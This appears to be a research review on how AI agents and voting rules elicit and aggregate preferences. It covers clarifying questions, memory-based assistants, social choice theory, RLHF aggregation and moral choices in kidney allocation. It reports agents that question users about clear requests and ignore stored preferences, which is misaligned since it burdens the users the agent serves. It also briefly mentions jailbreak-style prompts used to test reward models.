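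Like information gain in general, this reward also counts details that don't affect what the agent should do. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead reward a question for making the correct final answer more likely. Their method, CIGAsk, compares two versions of the conversation, one with the user's reply and one with the reply deleted:

reward = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)

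One question in the data is about a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the company's accounts list figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, learned nothing new and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, and then answered correctly. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probabilities used to score the model's questions, so the scoring doesn't change as the model learns. When the model being trained scored its own questions, its results were much worse.

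The formula can't reward or punish a model that never asks, so CIGAsk adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request. The table shows how a model with 7 billion parameters performed on 1,952 questions about financial documents, scored from 0 to 1 by how closely its answers matched the correct ones.

| Training | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
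|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus and penalties | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the reward for useful replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Even the full version may ask too often. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. At that rate, the model would question roughly 140 ambiguous requests and 218 clear ones in every thousand, so about 60% of its questions would be about clear requests. The method also needs training data with the ambiguous requests already labelled.

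*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model for software tasks to consider both whether a question was relevant and whether the user could answer it. The model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

Deng and colleagues, and Li, Wu and Meng, trained their models with simulated users, which are more helpful than real ones. Tang and colleagues compared how an ordinary simulated user and 19 people responded when an agent proposed an incorrect plan. The people left out the fact needed to correct the plan in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for the simulator. An agent trained on such a simulator could learn to rely on corrections that real users often don't provide.

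### Remembering a preference without using it

Many assistants now store preferences between conversations, but storing a preference doesn't ensure that the assistant will act on it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented users. They asked each system a direct question about each preference, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies. In a separate session, they gave the system a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic for someone allergic to pollen.

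When users stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of them but acted on only 37.7%. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9%. On average across direct statements, passing mentions and hints, even the best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of the preferences they could recall. They did worst with health preferences, where a mistake could be most harmful.

Dedicated memory software helped GPT-4o mini act on more of the preferences it recalled. It acted on 16.3% with the whole history in its prompt and 54.6% with Mem0, which extracts individual facts from conversations. To find out why Mem0 still failed, Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases where it had recalled a preference but not acted on it. Adding the original conversation to the prompt fixed 31% of these failures, so in those cases the software had not retrieved the right conversation for the task.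 In another 53%, the model succeeded only when the prompt stated the preference plainly. In the remaining 16%, it failed even then.

The users and their conversations were artificial, and GPT-4o mini is an old model. Still, *Leto* (2026), a newer memory system, has a similar problem. In one test, it gave the agent the relevant preference in 84% of cases, and the agent followed it in 64% of those. When the agent received the full conversation history instead, the history always included the preference, but the agent followed it only 3.3% of the time.

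Agents also fail to apply users' preferences about being asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether agents learn how each user wants to be helped. Systems that search their stored memories did no better than an agent with no memory, and sometimes failed to retrieve a preference they had saved. Even when given the right preference, the model often kept interacting in its usual way. A user may therefore have to tell such an agent repeatedly to stop checking every detail.

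## How can a group choose when its members' preferences are only partly known?

An agent that chooses for several people has to learn their preferences and also combine them, which economists call aggregation. It may not know how each person ranks the options, or it may know the rankings but not how strongly people feel. Even with a utility function for everyone, it may be unable to tell whether 0.6 on one person's scale is as much as 0.6 on another's. Further questions can complete the rankings and measure strength, but people's answers about their own preferences can't settle how their scales compare.

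### Choosing before every ballot is complete

Suppose three friends are choosing between pizza, curry and noodles, an example adapted from Lang's *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*. Dana has said only that pizza is her favourite, and Eli only that he prefers curry to pizza. Farah ranks noodles first, pizza second and curry third. Dana could have either of two rankings and Eli any of three, so there are six possible combinations of rankings for the group.

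*Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) defines two terms for elections in which voters' preferences are only partly known. A possible winner wins under at least one way of filling in the missing preferences, and a necessary winner wins under all of them. An agent that has found a necessary winner can stop asking questions.

The result depends on the voting rule. With three options, the Borda count gives each person's first choice two points, their second choice one and their last choice none. These are the totals in the six completions:

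| Dana's ranking | Eli's ranking | Pizza | Curry | Noodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, curry, noodles | Curry, pizza, noodles | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Pizza, curry, noodles | Curry, noodles, pizza | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pizza, curry, noodles | Noodles, curry, pizza | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Pizza, noodles, curry | Curry, pizza, noodles | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Pizza, noodles, curry | Curry, noodles, pizza | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Pizza, noodles, curry | Noodles, curry, pizza | 3 | 1 | 5 |

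All three dishes are possible winners, though curry can only tie, and none is a necessary winner. The agent can settle the choice by asking Eli whether he prefers pizza or noodles. If he says pizza, pizza wins whatever the other unknown preferences are, and if he says noodles, noodles wins or ties. The agent doesn't need to ask Dana about curry and noodles.

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, the agent should instead ask Eli to choose between curry and noodles. If Eli chose noodles, they would win with two votes. If Eli chose curry, all three dishes would tie.

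Listing every completion is impractical in larger elections, and for some rules there may be no good shortcut. In *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, Xia and Conitzer studied how hard it is to identify possible and necessary winners when the number of options can grow. For the Borda count, a computer can quickly check for a necessary winner by comparing the proposed winner with each rival, completing every ballot in the way that most helps that rival. The same problem is coNP-complete for the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise majority votes, so no method is fast on every election unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

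Finding possible winners is hard (NP-complete) for both rules and for most other common ones, though not for plurality. For the Borda count, it stays hard even if each ballot leaves at most four pairs of options undecided. Konczak and Lang had proposed a quick test that compares an option's best possible score with each rival's worst, but it can fail because two rivals can't both come last on the same ballot. An agent that only has to decide when to stop asking questions doesn't need to find the possible winners, only the necessary winner.

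### Which voter should the agent ask?

Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, apply minimax regret to elections in which voters' preferences are only partly known. An option's regret is the number of points by which it falls short of the true winner, and the method chooses an option whose maximum possible regret is smallest. For example, if pizza could fall at most two points short of noodles, noodles two short of pizza, and curry four short of noodles, the method would choose pizza or noodles.

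The agent then uses the current solution strategy described earlier to choose a question. If it would now pick pizza, the most dangerous rival is noodles. Dana and Farah have already revealed which of the two they prefer, so the agent asks Eli, "Pizza or noodles?", and the answer settles the election.

The option with the smallest maximum regret may be unable to win. Suppose 41 people each approve two dishes from a longer menu. Curry has exactly 20 approvals. Pizza and noodles have 10 each so far, and each of the other 21 people approves at least one of them. Pizza or noodles must therefore reach at least 21 and beat curry. But either one could finish with 10 approvals while the other gets 31, leaving it 21 behind. Curry can be at most 11 behind, so minimax regret selects curry. Lu and Boutilier don't regard this as a flaw, because the agent has to choose before it knows which of the other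 two is ahead.

They tested their method with the Borda count on two sets of real rankings. One has 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The other has 3,662 ballots from the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 2002 election, each ranking all 12 candidates. The table shows how many comparisons the average voter had to answer before the agent could be sure of the winner.

| How the agent chose questions | Sushi | Dublin North |
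|---|---|---|
| To reduce regret | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| To learn as many new preferences as possible | 20.6 | 31.8 |
| At random | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Asking for full rankings, with an efficient sorting method | 25 | 33 |

The agent needed about half as many comparisons as full rankings require, and far fewer for an approximate answer. In the Dublin data, 5.8 comparisons per voter reduced maximum regret to 18% of its starting value. Choosing questions to learn as much as possible about voters' preferences was no better than asking at random, because many of the answers didn't affect who would win.

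These savings depend on voters having somewhat similar preferences. In simulations where rankings were almost uniformly random, the agent needed nearly all the information. The Dublin test also left out more than 90% of the original ballots because those voters had not ranked every candidate, and people who can rank all 12 may be unusually easy to question. The agent also chooses each question based on everyone's earlier answers, so real voters would have to wait for each other. Lu and Boutilier suggest asking questions in batches instead.

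### The same rankings can hide different best choices

Even complete rankings may not show which option is best for the group. Suppose three people must share one of the three flats. The first two rank A over C over B, and the third ranks B over C over A. The table gives total utility for two sets of weights on the commute, both of which produce these rankings.

| Flat | Total if the weights are 0.65, 0.65 and 0 | Total if the weights are 1, 1 and 0 |
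|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.80 | 1.80 |

A majority prefers flat A in both cases. In the first case, the majority hardly cares whether it gets A or C, but the third person would be much worse off in A. Any rule that uses only the rankings must treat both cases the same way, so it will be wrong in at least one.

The distortion of a voting rule measures how wrong it can be:

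distortion = max (total utility of the best option / total utility of the chosen option)

The maximum covers every possible set of rankings and all the utilities that fit them. For the flatmates' rankings, the first two weights must be at least 0.6 and the third at most 0.4. If the rule picks A, the worst case is a total of 1.2 when C would give 1.8, a ratio of 1.5. If it picks C, the worst case is a total of 1.8 when A would give 2.4, a ratio of 1.33. Flat C is therefore the safest single choice. A lottery that picks A with probability 3/7 and C with probability 4/7 does better, with a ratio of 1.17 on average, although the flatmates may not want to choose their home at random.

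Without a limit on utilities, distortion can be infinite, since one person's preferences could outweigh everyone else's. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the limits researchers have tried. A common one is that each person's utilities add up to 1. Plurality's distortion is then at most m², where m is the number of options. Its winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, each of whom must give it a utility of at least 1/m. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and no option's average can exceed 1.

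No rule that picks a fixed winner can improve on this m² growth. Rules that use a lottery can reduce it to √m, and no lottery can do better, according to *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026). These results describe growth as m increases and omit constant factors, which can matter a lot when there are few options.

Another approach treats people and options as points in a space, like positions on a political map, and measures how poorly the winner suits each person by the distance between them. The best fixed-winner rule then has a distortion of 3, however many options there are. An example with two options shows why it can't be lower. Suppose half the voters choose a, half choose b, and the rule picks a. The first half may be midway between the two options, ½ from each, while the others are exactly at b, 1 from a. The average distance is then 0.75 to a and 0.25 to b, a ratio of 3.

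Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, list what rules can guarantee in this setting with different amounts of information:

| What the rule uses | Best distortion with a fixed winner | Best distortion with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| The share of voters who prefer each option in every pair | Between 3.18 and 3.83 | 3 |
| Shares for rankings of every three options | – | 2.33 |
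| Every voter's full ranking | 3 | Between 2.113 and 2.125 |

*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the upper figure for lotteries with full rankings. An agent therefore loses fairly little by collecting only pairwise comparisons instead of full rankings, if distances describe people's preferences well.

If they don't, it helps more to ask how strongly people feel. In one format, voters sort the options into groups separated by fixed levels of utility. According to *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026), with m options and t such levels, the best distortion for a fixed winner grows only as m^(1/t). For 100 options, the growth term is 10 with two levels, compared with 10,000 for rankings. The flatmates' agent could tell its two cases apart with one question, by asking the first flatmate to choose between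 flat A and a lottery with an 80% chance of the ideal flat. Someone with a weight of 1 would take flat A, and someone with a weight of 0.65 would take the lottery.

### Whose scale?

Adding up utilities assumes that one unit means the same for everyone. Suppose the weights are 1, 1 and 0, so flat A has the highest total. Doubling the third person's utilities doesn't change any of that person's choices, even between gambles. But it changes the totals to 2.0 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.4 for C, so flat C now looks best. Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and John Harsanyi disagreed about what information a social judgement may use.

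Arrow held that comparing different people's utilities has no meaning, and so worked only with rankings. Majority voting on rankings can go in circles. If one person ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1950 Arrow proved that the problem is general. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions:

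- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person always decides the group's ranking.

Sen replied that the impossibility comes from having too little information. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen showed that measuring each person's strength of preference separately is not enough to escape it. The measurements also have to be comparable between people, and what has to be comparable depends on the rule. Adding up utilities requires comparable gains and losses, while choosing the option that is best for whoever is worst off requires only comparable levels. The second rule selects flat C for both sets of weights, because C gives everyone 0.6 while A gives the third person nothing.

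Rough comparisons can also be useful. Suppose the weights are 0.65, 0.65 and 0, and the flatmates agree only that one unit for the third person is worth between half a unit and two units for the others. Flat C then has a higher total than A throughout that range, but B has a higher total than C if one unit for the third person is worth more than 1.25 units for the others. The agent can therefore rule out A but can't rank B and C.

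Harsanyi thought full comparisons were both possible and necessary. In 1955 he proved that if the preferences of each person and of the group follow expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so Harsanyi proposed imagining an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Someone who imagines an equal chance of being each of the flatmates with weights 1, 1 and 0 would expect a utility of 0.67 from flat A and 0.60 from flat C.

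Sen objected that numbers derived from gambles need not measure how well off anyone is. Two people could enjoy a flat equally and still accept different risks to get it. Harsanyi's thought experiment also requires the person imagining it to place everyone's experiences on one scale, the comparison Arrow considered meaningless.

Research on distortion assumes how different people's utilities compare. If each person's utilities must add up to 1, everyone has the same total influence, even if one person cares far more about the decision. An agent that uses this rule makes a judgement about fairness that it can't check against data.

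### Training a language model on everyone's answers

Developers who train a language model on comparisons from many people usually fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons, as if one person had made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a Borda count. If people compare every pair of responses equally often, the fitted utilities rank the responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. They use the term "hidden context" for differences between people that affect their answers but are missing from the data.

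In one example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.05 in utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 0.8. Mentioning it would raise average utility by 0.12, but users would prefer the answer without it in four out of five comparisons.

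Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if everyone always picks the response they prefer, no method can reliably recover average utility from comparisons, however many it collects. Mistakes make the problem easier, because people make more of them when they care less about the choice. Suppose a large population has the same mix of weights as the three flatmates. The table shows the share of comparisons each flat wins if people never make mistakes, and if they answer according to the Bradley–Terry model with T = 0.1.

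| Flat | No mistakes, either set of weights | T = 0.1, weights 0.65, 0.65 and 0 | T = 0.1, weights 1, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 53% | 66% |
| B | 33% | 37% | 33% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 51% |

The Borda count picks flat A for both populations if people compare flats without mistakes, but when they make mistakes it picks the flat with the highest total utility for each population. People with a weight of 0.65 choose C over A in 38% of comparisons, which shows that they prefer A only slightly.

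Counting wins would measure total utility correctly if the chance of choosing an option rose in proportion to its advantage in utility. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, the chance rises quickly at first and then levels off near 100%, so strong preferences count for too little. In the first population, flat A still wins more comparisons than B, although B has the higher total utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much utility this can lose. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone makes mistakes at the same temperature T. If each person answers one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

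(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), where β = 1/T

This is 1.31 for T = 0.5 and 5.0 for T = 0.1. The guarantee gets worse as people answer more consistently, because consistent answers reveal less about how strongly they feel. (All these figures assume unlimited data. With noisier answers, the agent needs more of them to learn anything.)

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than giving each response a score. Standard training, which is equivalent to the Borda count in the simplest setting, does worse. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since proved that this distortion is never more than twice the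 best possible figure, so it is at most 2.63 for T = 0.5 and 10.0 for T = 0.1.

Developers also restrict how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues found that, under this restriction, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the two responses in a comparison are not chosen independently. The guarantee for Nash learning stays the same.

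Alipour and Goyal's results also reverse an odd conclusion from the older theory. When people never make mistakes and each person's utilities add up to 1, plurality has the best possible growth in distortion, while the Borda count's distortion has no limit. A Borda winner could be everyone's second choice but worth nothing to anyone. With noisy answers, people would not consistently rank one worthless option above the others, so it couldn't win. Plurality, however, can do very badly when similar options split the vote.

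The assumption that everyone has the same T is strong. One person can give the same pattern of answers as another who cares half as much but answers twice as carefully. Assuming equal T therefore determines how people's utilities are compared, and it gives more influence to those who answer consistently.

### Serving groups differently

A chatbot can give different users different responses. Suppose half its users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the rest have the opposite preferences. A policy that treats all users the same can average at most 0.5. A chatbot with access to each user's preferences could average 1 by giving each user the answer they prefer.

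In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee of Nash learning to many groups at once, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group have the same favourite response, and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

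The developer has to name the groups in advance, and the system has to know who belongs to them. In the Pell Grant example, that would mean knowing or guessing a student's family income. The simulated comparisons also followed the model of mistakes that the theory assumes. The method can't help the three flatmates because they have to live in the same flat.

If developers don't know which differences matter, they can look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard model trained on both kinds of rating scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each response by the low end of its predicted range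 reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Using the low end suits this data because a wide range often meant that a response was helpful but harmful. It would not suit the Pell Grant case, where a wide range means that a few people badly need the information.

### When honest answers don't pay

So far we have assumed that everyone answers sincerely, but people who know how an agent will combine their answers may get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Suppose five people rank responses A, B and C for a chatbot. Three rank A over C over B, and two rank B over C over A. The Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, gives A six points, C five and B four. If the two in the minority claim to prefer C to B, C gets seven points and beats A, the response they like least. Siththaranjan and colleagues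 point out that raters who help to train language models have the same incentive to misreport.

Changing the voting rule can't remove this incentive altogether. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings and lets any of three or more options win. Under such a rule, either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, or one person always decides the result.

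Asking people how strong their preferences are doesn't help either. Suppose the flatmates' weights are 0.65, 1 and 0, and the agent adds up the utilities they report. Flat C wins with a total of 1.80, against 1.65 for flat A. If the first flatmate claims a weight of 1, A wins with a reported total of 2.00. The first flatmate gains 0.05, while the third loses 0.6.

The theorem doesn't show that successful lies are common. To plan one, a person usually needs to know roughly how others will vote, and a single rater among thousands has little influence. Computer scientists have also looked for rules that are hard to manipulate. Xia and Conitzer explain that liars who know everyone else's ballots face a version of the possible-winner problem, because they must find a way to fill in their own ballots that makes their candidate win. But a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy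 in most real elections. An agent that asks questions one at a time may also make lying easier, because Eli can guess from "Pizza or noodles?" that curry has been ruled out.

Under some rules, members cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. One such rule is to pick a member at random and choose that person's favourite option. Alipour and Goyal show, however, that the distortion of this rule grows in proportion to the number of options.

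*Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* (2018) mentions another solution, which is to assume that only some rankings can occur. In the example, the flats can be arranged in the order B, C, A, from the lowest rent to the best commute, and each person likes a flat less the further it is from their favourite in that order. The agent can then ask for each person's favourite and choose the middle favourite in that order, and nobody can gain by lying. If two people favour A and one favours B, the middle favourite is A. If the weights are 0.65, 0.65 and 0, flat A gives the flatmates a total utility of 1.30, while flat C would have given them 1.80.

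## Can machines learn moral judgements for decisions such as who gets a kidney?

Someone who chooses which of two strangers should get a kidney expresses a moral preference, a judgement about how to treat other people. Researchers elicit these preferences with the methods described so far, usually by asking for comparisons and fitting a weighted sum of features. "Utility" in this work is a priority score, which need not measure anyone's welfare, since a respondent may give a patient a low score because of past crimes.

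### Voting on what a car should do

The website Moral Machine shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks whom it should hit. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the answers to build a system that could make the choice for a car. They had 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors, about 14 each. The system works in four steps:

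1. Visitors compare pairs of outcomes that differ in features such as the number of victims and their ages.
2. The system fits a model to each visitor's answers. The model scores an outcome by a weighted sum of its features, plus random noise.
3. The system combines these models into one for the whole population.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the system uses the combined model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, then applies a voting rule.

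The last step applies only if the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

Different voting rules often pick different winners, as the previous section showed, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters here. The option with the highest average score wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option do worse because a voter ranks it higher. Plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule all meet these conditions.

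The rules agree because step 3 has already combined the conflicting voters into one. Suppose the three flatmates have weights of 0.65, 0.65 and 0. The average is 0.43, so flat C scores highest and every such rule picks it. But plurality and the Borda count would both pick flat A from the flatmates' own rankings. The important decision about aggregation is therefore how to combine the models.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

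Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors. Exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms to find the best set of swaps, and in most exchanges a committee decides how much weight each possible transplant gets.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to learn such weights from the public. They first asked 100 online workers to name four patient characteristics that a policy should consider and four that it should not. Age was named 80 times as acceptable and 10 times as unacceptable, although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept these three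 characteristics and dropped the rest, such as having dependants (18 and 5).

Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The healthy 30-year-old light drinker won 94.0% of comparisons. The healthy 70-year-old light drinker won 56.1%, and the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 43.5%.

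Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into a weight for each type of patient, but used the weights only to break ties. Suppose a patient could swap donors with either of two others, but not both. The standard algorithm chooses between those two based on details of the software, while the new one picks the patient with the higher weight. But if one set of swaps gives three people a kidney and another gives two, the new algorithm always chooses the set that gives three, whatever the patients' weights.

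In simulations, the weights considerably raised or lowered the chances of a transplant for patients who are hard to match, such as someone with type O blood whose donor has type A. The exact weights mattered little as long as the order of the patients stayed the same.

That result partly answers an objection from Noothigattu and colleagues. The weights record how often people prefer one patient to another. If 90% prefer the younger of two patients, the younger one's weight is nine times as large, but saving that patient isn't necessarily nine times as valuable.

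### Choosing a policy for housing or hospital beds

People can compare the expected results of whole policies instead of comparing individuals. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), Vayanos, Ye and colleagues designed a method for agencies such as the one that allocates housing in Los Angeles. More than 66,000 people there were homeless on any given night, and 22,769 homes had become available in the previous year. Black people returned to homelessness at almost twice the rate of white people.

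The researchers used the records of 22,165 homeless adults to design 25 possible policies and estimate their effects. They described each policy by 17 features, including how many people would still have a home after a year, how this differed by race, age and gender, and how simple the policy was. The agent then asks a policy-maker to compare pairs of policies, choosing questions that limit how bad its final recommendation could be.

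The method allows for mistakes by giving the answers a shared error budget. After k answers, the budget is

Γ(k) = 2σ√k × erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

where σ is the assumed size of a typical error, p is the intended chance that the errors stay within the budget, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of a standard function in statistics. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the budget is 0.18 after one answer and 0.57 after ten. If someone picks flat A over flat B, an agent with a budget of 0.18 rules out only values of w below 0.41, instead of every value below 0.5.

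Vayanos and colleagues tested the method on simulated policy-makers. After seven questions, it consistently recommended the best of the 25 policies to those who made no errors, and one of the best six to those who did. They planned to question the real policy-makers in Los Angeles.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested the method on online workers in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They asked participants to imagine working at a hospital in May 2020 with too few critical-care beds for its COVID-19 patients. Participants compared policies by the number of life-years saved, the overall survival rate and, for each of six age groups, the chances of getting a bed and of surviving. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random, with either set first. In the final question, they compared the policies that the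 two sets of answers had led to.

Of the 193 people whose answers the researchers kept, 94 preferred the method's final policy, 61 preferred the other final policy, and the rest had no preference. This is good evidence that well-chosen questions help. It is weaker evidence that the final policy reflected anyone's considered view, because participants spent an average of six and a half minutes on the whole survey, or less than 20 seconds per comparison.

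None of these four studies reports a real decision based on the preferences it elicited. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say that doctors, policy-makers and participants in kidney exchanges would need to be involved before anyone adopted such weights.

### The same question on another day

People answered each of these surveys only once, so the results couldn't show whether they would give the same answers a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six that were repeated every time with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another. The table shows four of the repeated choices from the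 larger study.

| Patient A | Patient B | Chose A | Individuals gave their own usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years of life gained, 1 elderly dependant, 5 years waiting, 30 hours' work a week, overweight | 10 years gained, no dependants, 5 years waiting, no work, morbidly obese | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 25 years gained, 2 dependants, 5 years waiting, 10 hours' work, normal weight | 20 years gained, 1 dependant, 7 years waiting, 30 hours' work, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
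| 10 years gained, 1 dependant, 5 years waiting, 20 hours' work, underweight | 20 years gained, no dependants, 3 years waiting, 40 hours' work, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| 5 years gained, no dependants, 7 years waiting, 20 hours' work, normal weight | 10 years gained, 2 dependants, 3 years waiting, 30 hours' work, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People hardly ever changed their answers to easy questions. For controversial ones, Boerstler and colleagues put the overall rate of change at about 10–18%. This is how often people departed from their own usual answer, so two interviews would disagree more often. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and each answer is independent, two of their answers to the same question will differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time.

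Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated questions. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual ones. Answers were least stable when a person's other answers implied that the two patients had similar priority, so the unstable answers were probably close calls.

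The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time, while models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. But models fitted to answers generated from a fixed rule agreed 89% of the time, so people were also less consistent than a rule.

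*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the pattern in a larger study, which followed 404 people over three to five sessions and described patients by eight features, including past violent crimes. Depending on the question, people gave an answer different from their usual one 6–20% of the time.

### Noise or a change of mind?

Suppose two people each see the same pair of patients ten times. One picks patient A five times and then patient B five times, while the other alternates. Both get the lowest possible stability score, 50%. But the first seems to have changed their mind, while the second may be guessing or may consider the patients equally deserving.

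To tell such cases apart, Keswani and colleagues look at whether a person's answers to repeated questions vary and whether the models fitted to different sessions disagree. They also track how many features each model relies on and how the weights move. They divided participants at the median on both measures of stability:

| Answers | Models | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
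| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They relied on fewer features, having started with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many features, but the weights changed a lot |

These patterns still have more than one explanation. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, so their latest answers should count most. Or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence. People in the last group may have been reconsidering their values, or they may have been answering almost at random, in which case an average of all their answers would be a better guide than the latest one.

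Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can hardly show which explanation is right for a particular person. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

Instability also makes people harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For a small language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but it did worse for all groups. For the least stable people, predictions usually became less accurate as time passed.

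Instability affects a majority vote less, provided both sides are equally unstable. Suppose 55% of people usually favour patient A, 45% usually favour patient B, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. A single survey would then show 53.6% for A, so A still wins but by a smaller margin. A tool that advises one doctor based on that doctor's own past answers doesn't have this protection, because it doesn't combine answers from many people.

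### The most informative questions are the least reliable

Active learning chooses each question based on earlier answers. It tends to favour close calls because they reveal the most about how someone weighs different factors, but people answer those questions least consistently.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) used simulated people to find out when this becomes a problem. They tested two active methods against random questions, using up to 50 comparisons.

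If people sometimes misjudged a comparison but their weights stayed fixed, the better active learning method, which was Bayesian, beat random questions even with a lot of noise. But if the weights varied from one question to the next, active learning was rarely better than random questions. An agent therefore needs to know what kind of noise it faces, as well as how much.

When the person changed their mind partway through, it caused more trouble if there were many features. With five features, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within 20 comparisons, even after the person switched to completely new weights. With ten features and a late change, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit preferences the person no longer held.

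These simulations don't contradict the COVID-19 experiment, in which well-chosen questions worked better than random ones. Participants in that experiment answered all the questions in one short session and had little time to change their minds.

### People who would rather not choose

Many surveys make people pick one of two patients even if they consider both equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice matters to the patients even if the decision-maker is indifferent. If 52.9% of answers favour one patient, a system that always follows the majority gives that patient the kidney every time.

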